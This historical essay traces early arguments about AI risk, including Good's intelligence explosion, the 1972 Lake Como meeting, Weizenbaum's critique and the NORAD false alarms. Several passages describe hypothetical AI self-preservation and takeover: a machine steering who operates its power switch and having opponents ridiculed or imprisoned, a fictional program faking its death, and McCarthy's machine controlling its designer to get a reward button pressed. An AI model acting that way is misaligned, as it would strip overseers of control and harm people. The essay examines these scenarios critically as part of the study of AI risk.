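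In 1962 Good described the steps in more detail. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million had been in human form, so the step from lizard to baby should be much shorter than the step to the lizard. A machine at the level of a baby would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a little more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design one that was larger and far more economical. By "explosive" he meant much faster than any science had developed before.

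The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). There Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With his earlier papers to fill the gaps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
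3. It will therefore be able to design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine will be able to design a better one still, and so on, with improvements that stay large and keep coming quickly.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first premise was a forecast, and Good's dates for it were badly wrong, but he did have an answer to an objection from B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed, in a passage that Barrat reprints in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine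 for twice the price.

The second premise is hard to deny, because it follows from Good's definition. The third is less secure than it looks. A machine that outdoes any one engineer can improve on one engineer's work, but it might not outdo the combined efforts of the thousands of people who would have contributed to the first ultraintelligent machine over many decades. Good partly answered this in his 1962 paper, pointing out that machines could link up and act as a single machine, while human committees have to use "the slow medium of speech".

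The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise. Suppose each machine designs a successor 50% more intelligent than itself. After ten generations, the machines will be almost 58 times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose the improvement halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. The machines will still get better with every generation, but they will never reach two and a half times the intelligence of the first. Nobody can measure intelligence this precisely, but the first three premises hold in both cases, and the outcomes are completely different.

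Much later, the philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument in detail in *The Singularity*, crediting Good with the basic idea. He found that the argument depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. A critic can therefore accept that machines will surpass people but deny that each increase in intelligence will lead to another of the same size.

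Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might reach a "ceiling", leaving people with machines good at looking things up, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry. He thought the main hope of an intelligence explosion would then be breeding human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave little reason for this beyond the expected speed of electronics. In a footnote, he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become "mentally unbalanced", as some businesses and countries seem to.

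One of the book's other editors added a different objection in brackets at the end of the chapter. Some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would make slow progress on them. If designing better minds is one of these problems, the fourth premise fails even if there is no ceiling, because each step takes longer than the last. Nobody in 1962 had evidence that could settle the point, and the word "unquestionably", which Good used about the explosion in both 1962 and 1965, was too strong.

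The argument for an intelligence explosion is about how able machines will become, not what they will do, so it does not establish that people would lose control of them. Good addressed control in a proviso that, Barrat complains, people usually cut from the quotation. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the text that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he then called it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it was "sometimes worthwhile" to take science fiction seriously.

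The proviso is circular, because a machine willing to explain honestly how to control it is already largely under control. Any other machine may give advice that suits itself. Good returned to the idea in 1982, when he wrote about ethical machines. He observed that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and that nobody could rule out the approach of building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. Under that approach, people would build the machine before they knew what it should value.

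Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought that such machines would create social problems, but might be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He accepted the danger because he believed people needed the machines.

### The power switch

In 1970 Good addressed an objection that many people still raise first, that someone can switch off a machine if it misbehaves. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his reply that the machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation"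 of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

Early in this story, the machine gives people reasonable advice, and they follow it without being forced. Relying on the switch means relying on the people next to it, and a machine that is good at giving advice can influence who those people are and what they want. Fredkin made a similar point to McCorduck a few years later.

The story assumes that the machine would want to stay on, but in the passage quoted Good did not say why. Samuel could have objected that a machine with no will has no fear of death. The usual answer now is that almost any aim gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the aim while it is off. Staying on would then be one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". According to the timeline, an early version of this idea appears in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977),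 in which a computer program learns to protect itself and acquire resources, and at one point fakes its own death.

Keeping human operators and ignoring any advice the machine gave about them would also help. A careful organisation could do this, but a writer named Cade had argued in 1966 that competition between countries would make it difficult. Cade expected governments to use intelligent machines for major policy decisions. A government that restricted the information it gave the machine would get worse advice, but one that did not would surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Countries that did not hold back would dominate those that did. On this account, people would lose control without any machine disobeying them, because each government would choose to give it up.

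Good believed that somebody should be studying the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine. He accepted that the chance of one arriving soon might be small, but thought its effects would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. He hoped that people would have discussed "the implications and the safeguards" thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed founding an association to do so. Since this work would take few resources, one could reject his dates, and even doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen, and still agree that the subject should be studied.

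When Good discussed human extinction in 1970, he did not treat it as the worst possible outcome. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world" that was complex but pointless. He gave this world a value of zero and preferred it to a society in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, because he thought such a society had negative value.

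### Minsky and careless design

In the same year *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that if people were lucky the machines might decide to "keep us as pets". The quotation is one of the most famous warnings of the period, but it is weak evidence of what Minsky said because it comes from the same unreliable article as the three-to-eight-year forecast that he denied making. His denial concerned the forecast, so he may still have made the remark about pets, perhaps as a joke.

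A much better source for Minsky's views is his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a science fiction novella by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician who published his own warning about superhuman machines in 1993. Minsky argued that it is always risky to tell a servant what we want and leave the means to the servant, because the more freedom the servant has, the more ways our wishes can go wrong. Like Wiener, he mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

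Minsky thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful by learning and improving their own abilities. In such machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their own goals ahead of ours. Even well-meaning machines might do harm. His example was Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which machines are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They guard people so thoroughly that they interfere with everything anyone does and lobotomise those who resist.

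Minsky thus combined Wiener's argument with Good's. Wiener had explained how a machine could do harm while following its instructions, but his machines were dangerous mainly because they were fast. Good had explained how machines could become far more capable than people, but said little about why their aims would be wrong. In Minsky's version, the aims are wrong because of an ordinary design error, and the machine's growing power makes the error impossible to correct. His argument also fills the gap in Turing's talk, since a machine with a slightly mistaken goal has a reason to take control if people would otherwise stop it.

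Minsky was writing about fiction and about machines he knew did not exist, and he gave no date or probability. But he was a founder of the field, and he wrote under his own name that a small mistake could be enough, so the warning does not depend on a magazine reporter's honesty.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he quoted the claim, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He called people "lemmings" and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

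Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, learned of the biography after Good's death while researching a book about the dangers of AI. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, remembered that Good had changed his mind and then found the biography among his papers. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat believed that Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew of it. Barrat had a thesis to support, but he quotes Good at some length and Pendleton's memory agrees, so there is little reason to doubt that Good changed his mind.

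In 1962, Good had recognised that America and Russia might each build a machine, and had worried that the two could come into conflict. His solution was that the machines would meet "at a summit conference", possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. He thought this could lead to world government, and he ultimately wanted only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. By 1998 he no longer expected anyone to be in control, and his view had changed more about the people competing to build the machine than about the machine itself.

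## The case for waiting: the 1972 Lake Como meeting and the first opinion poll

In 1970 Good called for an association to study the dangers of very intelligent machines. A similar group, ten men from AI research and industry, met once, from 11 to 15 June 1972, at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose. They listed several, including loss of control, and then signed a conclusion that the technology needed more time to develop. Their organiser, Donald Michie, also polled computer scientists on the risk of a machine takeover. About half of those who answered thought the risk was more than negligible.

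### Planning the meeting

In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), the historian Rosamund Powell reconstructed the meeting from the papers of Michie and its host, the Rockefeller Foundation. Michie was in touch with the foundation by August 1970. In April 1971 he planned to discuss "some very startling social repercussions" under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". The threats he had in mind were unemployment, damage to people's opinion of their own intellect, and "military dangers". By the time the group met, the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which covered good effects as well as bad and no longer made anyone in particular responsible for them.

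Michie had written little on the subject and relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that important effects often have unnoticed origins. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, which caused illness. He also argued that nobody could settle whether a machine should act as a judge by measuring outcomes, because the question was a moral one. Michie sent the paper to the foundation to support his application, but Gregory did not go to Lake Como.

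Michie's group consisted of John McCarthy and Cordell Green from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM, Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency. Balfour was the only one with no background in the field, and Michie called him the "lay assessor".

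Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a "bona fide member" of the conference. William Olson, the villa's director, counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so it is hard to tell what she contributed. Olson thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

The background reading was also narrow. Michie chose Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, a recent article by Weizenbaum on the computer's effects on society, and some technical papers that did not mention the subject. He left out Wiener's 1960 article, so the reading did not include Wiener's argument about fast machines.

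### What the group discussed

Green's outline, which Powell found among Michie's papers, lists several dangers. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Cities might be run by automatic networks without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or enable a "democratic tyranny" with better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing people. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

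Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, described how people might lose control of a city. Computer networks would run its telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and engineers would gradually join them together using conventional technology. They would then probably add planning and decision-making abilities that other researchers had developed for robots in space and under the sea. The city's inhabitants could end up depending on a system that nobody fully understood or controlled. The machines would not need to be cleverer than people or have goals of their own, and each step would look like an ordinary improvement.

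Michie suggested countermeasures that included auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. The group considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases to guard against megalomaniacs. But a state that watched who used the databases would gain some of the techniques of "social detection" that the group had also listed as a danger.

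Several of the other remedies amounted to more of the kind of research the participants already did. Powell credits them with accepting that governments might have to limit some projects, but she found them largely unwilling to consider limits on their own research.

They also listed benefits, such as a richer mental life for ordinary people, tools for artists and composers, and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to science. Green recorded that opinions differed on the idea that people might merge with intelligent machines into "mixed societies". In Powell's account, nobody at the meeting compared machine intelligence with nuclear weapons or discussed human extinction, although Good's paper had raised the possibility that people would become redundant.

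The conclusion they all signed acknowledged that computer science and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences". But it said machine intelligence would need more time to be "developed to any significant degree", and it committed nobody to further work.

### The first poll

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked how many years it would take to build a machine with roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, atrophy or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Powell's description of the questionnaire does not include the answers.

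He later published results from a larger group of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. Powell says this group answered the same survey. Of those who answered the question about a takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human culture, which is compatible with thinking it carries a substantial risk.

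The respondents were cautious about dates. According to the *Michie Survey* page by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, they were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counted 63 forecasts and put the median at fifty years, or 2022. That was further off than the median in almost every survey taken between 1972 and 2015. There seem to have been only five options, so some people who chose fifty years might have preferred thirty-five. By January 2015, only a little over a quarter of the forecasts had proved wrong. The poll suggests that by 1972 most of the field was much less optimistic than the few people who had made the famous public predictions of the 1950s and 1960s.

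The poll is weaker evidence about how dangerous intelligent machines would be than about when they would arrive. Michie plotted the forecast dates on a graph, but he reported the answers to the takeover question only as "about half", "most" and "a few", and he did not say how many people skipped it. He also did not say how the 67 respondents were chosen or how many others had refused. Respondents had to interpret "takeover" for themselves, and an "overwhelming" risk could mean that it was almost certain or that it would be terrible. The published results also do not show whether the people who worried were those who expected such machines soon. Michie admitted that there was no "objective basis" for forecasts of this kind and that he could only record samples of opinion.

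Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Fredkin's complaint that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry. If even a third of Michie's respondents thought the risk substantial, Fredkin had many potential allies. The colleagues who privately agreed with him could have said so in an anonymous questionnaire, though Michie did not say whether his was anonymous.

### McCarthy's argument

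McCarthy gave the best reasons for waiting in a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972, which set out the position he would take at the meeting. He wrote it from Stanford's computer science department, although Powell places him at MIT.

He began by agreeing with much of what Turing and Good had said. He thought it was probably possible to make programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". He also thought robots and people were unlikely to live as equals, because a machine that matched humans would far surpass them once the next generation of computer arrived. But building such machines would require fundamental discoveries, perhaps by another Newton or Einstein, and nobody knew whether that would take five years or five hundred.

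McCarthy did not think such machines would seek power. He thought giving a computer motives as complex as a human's would take deliberate effort, and that it would be easier and better to make one that told people how to achieve their goals within set limits. People could also devise safeguards that let them understand what would happen if they took its advice. He therefore thought that policy on human-level AI "can wait till we know more about it". Anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it would know far more about the effects of different policies than anyone did in 1972, and could also ask the machine about them.

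McCarthy also argued that restrictions would hold back useful work in the meantime. He compared giving up AI in science to mountaineers refusing to land on a summit by helicopter. If science was going to become a game, he wrote, it was "better later than sooner", because humanity had too many urgent problems to reject anything that might help.

The argument for waiting is stronger than a claim that the danger was far away, because a safeguard has to suit the machine it controls, and in 1972 nobody knew what that machine would be like. Later events partly support this. As Powell notes, researchers largely replaced the Lake Como group's approach, in which people wrote out a program's knowledge and reasoning as symbols, with neural networks. Detailed rules for the programs of 1972 might have been of little use by the time AI became powerful. But she also points out that many of the harms the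 group predicted arrived anyway, through methods it had not considered. The group could evidently foresee some of the dangers without knowing the design, even if remedies were harder to plan.

McCarthy's argument depends on people understanding AI before they succeed in building it, and he saw that they might not. Another approach, he wrote, was to build a system that improved itself in ways people did not understand, and this "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". In his example, a designer rewards a machine by pressing a button, and the machine is programmed to get the button pressed. It might do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". This explains, better than Turing or Good had, why a machine with no human ambitions might take control. McCarthy thought that existing attempts at this approach were too primitive to be dangerous and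 that his own approach was more likely to succeed.

Waiting might also leave very little time between knowing enough to make a policy and needing one, if human-level AI could be only five years away and a much more intelligent machine would follow with the next computer. Asking the machine for advice would help only if people could already trust it, and Good's proviso had the same problem. McCarthy's partial answer was a machine that gave advice and had no ambitions of its own, but he did not say how anyone would check that they had built one.

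Michie later noted that Britain's Medical Research Council had "recently" supported a six-month moratorium on some genetic engineering while scientists drew up new safeguards. He said machine intelligence might one day raise "legitimate concerns of that character", and that he would certainly support such a "holding operation" if it did. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) dates the researchers' appeal to the summer of 1974. Michie must have made his remark after that, probably in 1974 or 1975, so it is not evidence of what he thought at Lake Como.

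The comparison supports waiting, but not for long. The biologists paused before any accident had happened because they feared that a new microbe might spread beyond control. But their experiments were already possible, while nobody in the 1970s could build the machine that worried Good. By Michie's standard, research could continue until dangerous work became possible, so somebody had to watch for that moment.

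Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) started from much the same premise as McCarthy but reached a different conclusion. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, they accepted that machines were still remote from human thought, but argued that understanding the effects of computer applications became more important as those applications gained influence over human affairs. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's answers and may then revise their own.

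They described the study again in IEEE Spectrum (1974). Forty-one AI experts judged a list of 21 possible products. For most of the products the article describes, the experts expected prototypes by the mid-1980s, including an automatic medical diagnostician by about 1980 and a typewriter that could take dictation at normal speed by the mid-1980s. The method took about five hours of each expert's time, and some who disliked it gave half-hearted answers. The 1973 paper also includes a table that appears to repeat Michie's results, so they were later counted as two separate surveys.

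The group worried about robots with "mobility, speed, strength, and unpredictability" moving among people, and that fewer people would make decisions. They proposed a review board like those in medicine, made up of AI researchers with legal and political advisers, which could recommend laws and set standards. They knew forecasts were unreliable, but pointed out that people had to make decisions for the distant future all the time, as when they designed new buildings, normally to last a hundred years.

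### The Lighthill report and the charge of bad faith

Powell calls the group's claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate "disingenuous", and attributes it both to threats to funding and to the researchers' confident, politically informed views about the future. Her most obvious evidence is that they spent five days speculating. They also filled in a forecasting questionnaire and listed specific risks, many of which she considers accurate.

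The threat to funding came from a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, had asked him for it, and McCarthy wrote in his review that it was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill described the *Lighthill Report* (1972) as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading. He divided the field into automation, computer-based study of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which was largely robot building. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought work on factory automation had brought real gains and computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was far more dismissive of pure AI research.

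Michie's robot at Edinburgh belonged to the category of research that Lighthill called the bridge. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, recalled that Lighthill asked to see the robot when he visited but did not want to see it run or hear its project leaders explain it. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

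Powell argues that as this threat grew, Michie turned from warning about his field to defending it. The plan of April 1971 was entirely about dangers, whereas Green's outline of 1972 gives roughly equal space to benefits. The order of events, including one date from the British Library's catalogue of Michie's papers, gives her argument some support:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1971 | Michie plans a meeting on threats and "social responsibility" | Powell |
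| June 1971 | An adviser to the Rockefeller Foundation comments on Gregory's paper, "Social implications of intelligent machines" | Powell |
| September 1971 | Flowers writes to Lighthill, apparently to ask for the report | Agar |
| February 1972 | Lighthill writes to Michie | Agar |
| Late March 1972 | Michie's correspondence uses the title "Social implications" | British Library |
| June 1972 | The Lake Como meeting takes place | Michie (1973) |
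| June 1972 | The research council's computing committee recommends more support for machine intelligence | Michie (1990) |
| July 1972 | Lighthill dates his report | Lighthill |
| August 1972 | Michie writes a response to it | Agar |
| February 1973 | Michie's robot project is cancelled, and *Nature* publishes the poll | Michie (1990), Michie (1973) |
| April 1973 | The council publishes Lighthill's report | Michie (1990) |

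Michie knew about Lighthill's work before the meeting. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". This sounds defiant, as Powell says, but it also suggests Michie thought Lighthill might still be won over. Michie also had some reason for hope in June, because the council's own committee wanted to spend more on his subject. That detail comes from Michie himself, who was still angry with Lighthill in 1990 and wanted to show that the report had bypassed the proper procedure. The change of title may have a simpler explanation. Gregory's paper already had "social implications" in its title, and the foundation's advisers were reading it about three months before Flowers wrote to Lighthill.

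Lighthill's report is an even weaker explanation for what the other participants did. Only Michie and Landin held permanent posts at British universities, and the council's decisions did not determine the budgets of IBM, Xerox or Mitsubishi. Powell notes that public money for basic research was also getting scarcer in America, which could have made others cautious. But McCarthy, who argued most clearly for waiting, had much less to lose from the report than Michie, who wanted to continue the discussion. If fear for British funding had been the main reason to wait, one would expect the reverse. Michie also published the takeover question in *Nature* in the same month that he lost his robot project, which seems unlikely if he wanted to hide the risks from research funders.

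The word "disingenuous" is particularly doubtful for McCarthy. Powell relies on a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, which reports that he said it was "too early to speculate" and that he refused to attend. Powell herself corrects the claim that he refused. In his letter, McCarthy speculated freely but said that policy could wait. He was writing privately to a colleague, he named a danger in his own field, and he warned that the meeting might "just waste each other's time". He seems to have meant what he said, and his doubts about going may have led to the story that he stayed away.

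Powell has a stronger case when she says that McCarthy's confidence was itself speculation. He had little evidence that safeguards would be adequate or that AI would clarify the consequences of policies. Both beliefs suited someone who wanted to keep building AI, though he could have held them sincerely. Powell also acknowledges that further research is needed to establish how funding and optimism combined in each participant's case.

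### No second meeting

McCarthy's argument for delaying policy was hardly a reason to stop studying the question, and Michie tried to continue. In *Nature* he described the Lake Como outline as an early stage of work "expected to occupy a number of years", and in 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year project with the same group. He admitted that the group had treated the educational and political questions only "superficially". Balfour advised against the project because there "seemed rather little support" among the others.

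Michie then tried to bring them together at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants. He began looking outside the field for what he called "broadening influences", inviting the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He separated the planned meeting from his regular workshop on machine intelligence, partly because the researchers who attended it showed so little interest. In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh.

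These failures are better evidence of how seriously the group took the problem than the cautious statement it signed. The project would have cost little and required no one to stop building anything. By the mid-1970s, Michie's main correspondent about it within the group was Balfour, the banker.

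## The case that the real danger lay elsewhere

While Michie was still trying to arrange a second meeting, Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a fierce attack on AI from inside the field. He feared that people would give machines decisions that no machine should make, rather than that machines would seize control. In the 1980s, other computer scientists made a narrower objection of this kind when they opposed relying on computers in nuclear weapons systems. Unlike the Lake Como group, they built an organisation that lasted for decades, but the catastrophe they wanted to prevent was a nuclear war started by computer error.

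### Decisions for people alone

Weizenbaum had seen how people treated ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychotherapist. The software engineer David Parnas recalled in a later column, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that some users believed they were talking to a person. Others knew it was a machine and still wanted to consult it. ELIZA had no information about the subjects it discussed, so their trust in it had little to do with its competence.

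Weizenbaum's book attacked some uses of AI without denying that AI was possible, according to lecture notes on the book, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that somebody could program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion and other things that no calculation includes. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains that he thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom and should therefore never make important decisions. Another page of the St Andrews notes, *What computers shouldn’t do*, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples.

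Weizenbaum also objected that nobody could understand large AI programs. The lecturer illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how it works in general but not why it made a particular move. A judge who relied on such a program could not tell a defendant the reason for their sentence.

Engineers might one day answer this objection by building programs that people could understand, but no engineering could answer the objection about compassion, because even a machine that sentenced every defendant perfectly would only have calculated the sentences. That makes the objection about compassion hard to refute, but also hard to defend to anyone a better machine would help. Human judges are sometimes cruel or careless, and a defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate machine.

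More broadly, Weizenbaum criticised what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of asking only which means will work. He told a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral objections were enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Nobody in this story lost control of a machine. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" existing pressures towards a mechanistic image of human beings.

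In a hostile review, McCarthy warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. In his reply, Weizenbaum (1976) called this claim "bizarre and absurd" and complained that McCarthy had misread him as arguing mainly that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He said his main point, if he had one, was that no single way of seeing the world was enough to understand it, whether it came from computing, science, religion or politics.

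McCarthy agreed that computers should not do tasks that nobody should do, but he likened the objection to computer psychiatrists to old religious objections to human dissection. He had a point, because if treating the mind as a mechanism helps patients, refusing to do so harms them. But the comparison does not address the worry about programs that nobody understands, because a surgeon who has studied anatomy can explain an operation, while the user of such a program cannot explain its advice. The two men were still arguing ten years later, when McCarthy wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) that he had already dealt with such views "at more than sufficient length".

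Others were more sympathetic. Buchanan (1976), who was at McCarthy's university, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from the challenge "to sharpen our moral criteria". A few people at MIT held a short seminar with Weizenbaum, and one of them, who signed himself Ben, praised McCarthy's review but sent him a list of good points that he thought the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured.

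Weizenbaum's position is closer to the fear of a takeover than it first appears. Cade had imagined governments surrendering control to machines by letting them make more and more decisions. A government that followed Weizenbaum's rule could not lose control in that way.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American armed forces already depended on computers to detect a nuclear attack. Inside a mountain in Colorado, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed data from satellites and radars and passed its findings to other command posts. Its computers gave false warnings of a Soviet attack on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980.

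The 1979 false alarm at NORAD happened because someone gave working computers the wrong data. A technician had put a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack into a computer mistakenly connected to the live warning system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, as UPI (2019) reported, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter of the "tremendous danger". NORAD afterwards installed a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

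In 1980 a faulty chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages, and its staff had no display showing what the other command posts were receiving.

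Early on 3 June, a screen at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About a hundred bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The false warnings came from a faulty computer chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and three days after the first alarm the false warnings and the alert happened again.

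The Senate asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Officers had realised within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts showed different attacks. The senators thought that in a real sense the system had worked, because people had caught the machine's error. But the auditors wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

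*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, gives a less flattering picture of the officers. It reports that the bomber alert on 3 June ended 33 minutes after the first false reading. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40 a.m., but nine minutes later a duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, which set off further preparations for war. On 6 June the bomber crews went to their aircraft again, although everybody already knew that the system was producing errors. As the senators said, the people involved did prevent anything irreversible. But they also kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the screen, even in peacetime, when they had good reason to doubt that an attack was coming.

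### The profession organises

In October 1981, computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where two of the men at Lake Como had worked, began discussing the subject over Xerox's electronic message system. These discussions led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. The group incorporated in 1983 and lasted until 2013. Finn and DuPont's history of the group describes its founders as worried about nuclear destruction. Early members studied military planning documents and criticised them mainly on technical grounds, but were also willing to question their own profession's economic interests.

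Others shared their concern. Virginia Schaefer, whose *‘Launch On Warning’* discussed the false alarms, belonged to a group called High Technology Professionals for Peace. Smith's (1985) paper on the limits of proving programs correct was written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at an international congress of physicians.

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the fullest technical case, with help from several CPSR members. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) agreed with most reviewers that the false alarms had not brought the United States close to launching its missiles. He worried more about a computer error during a crisis, when officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning and each side's preparations could alarm the other.

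Borning thought the hardest problem was to specify what a computer should do in every situation it might meet. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9%. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought of when specifying how the system should act. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would therefore not have prevented the false alarm.

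Engineers usually find such omissions by using a system for a long time. They soon found this one because the moon rises often. But nobody could safely test how the American and Soviet warning systems would behave if both countries were on high alert at once. Borning described a night during the Suez crisis of 1956 when American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey. The jets were a flock of swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations, but together they had looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

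Borning therefore opposed launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The policy had a serious argument behind it, because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos, and a country that waited might lose its own. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system that would launch about fifty missiles unarmed and arm them in flight if the order came. He calculated that even if a thousand random signals reached the missiles every minute, the risk of one matching the firing code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

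Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading. Garwin had calculated the risk from random signals and left out many other possible failures. His plan would rely on one kind of sensor, while the existing system used two. The Soviet Union might also fire back if it saw fifty missiles approaching, because it would not know they were unarmed.

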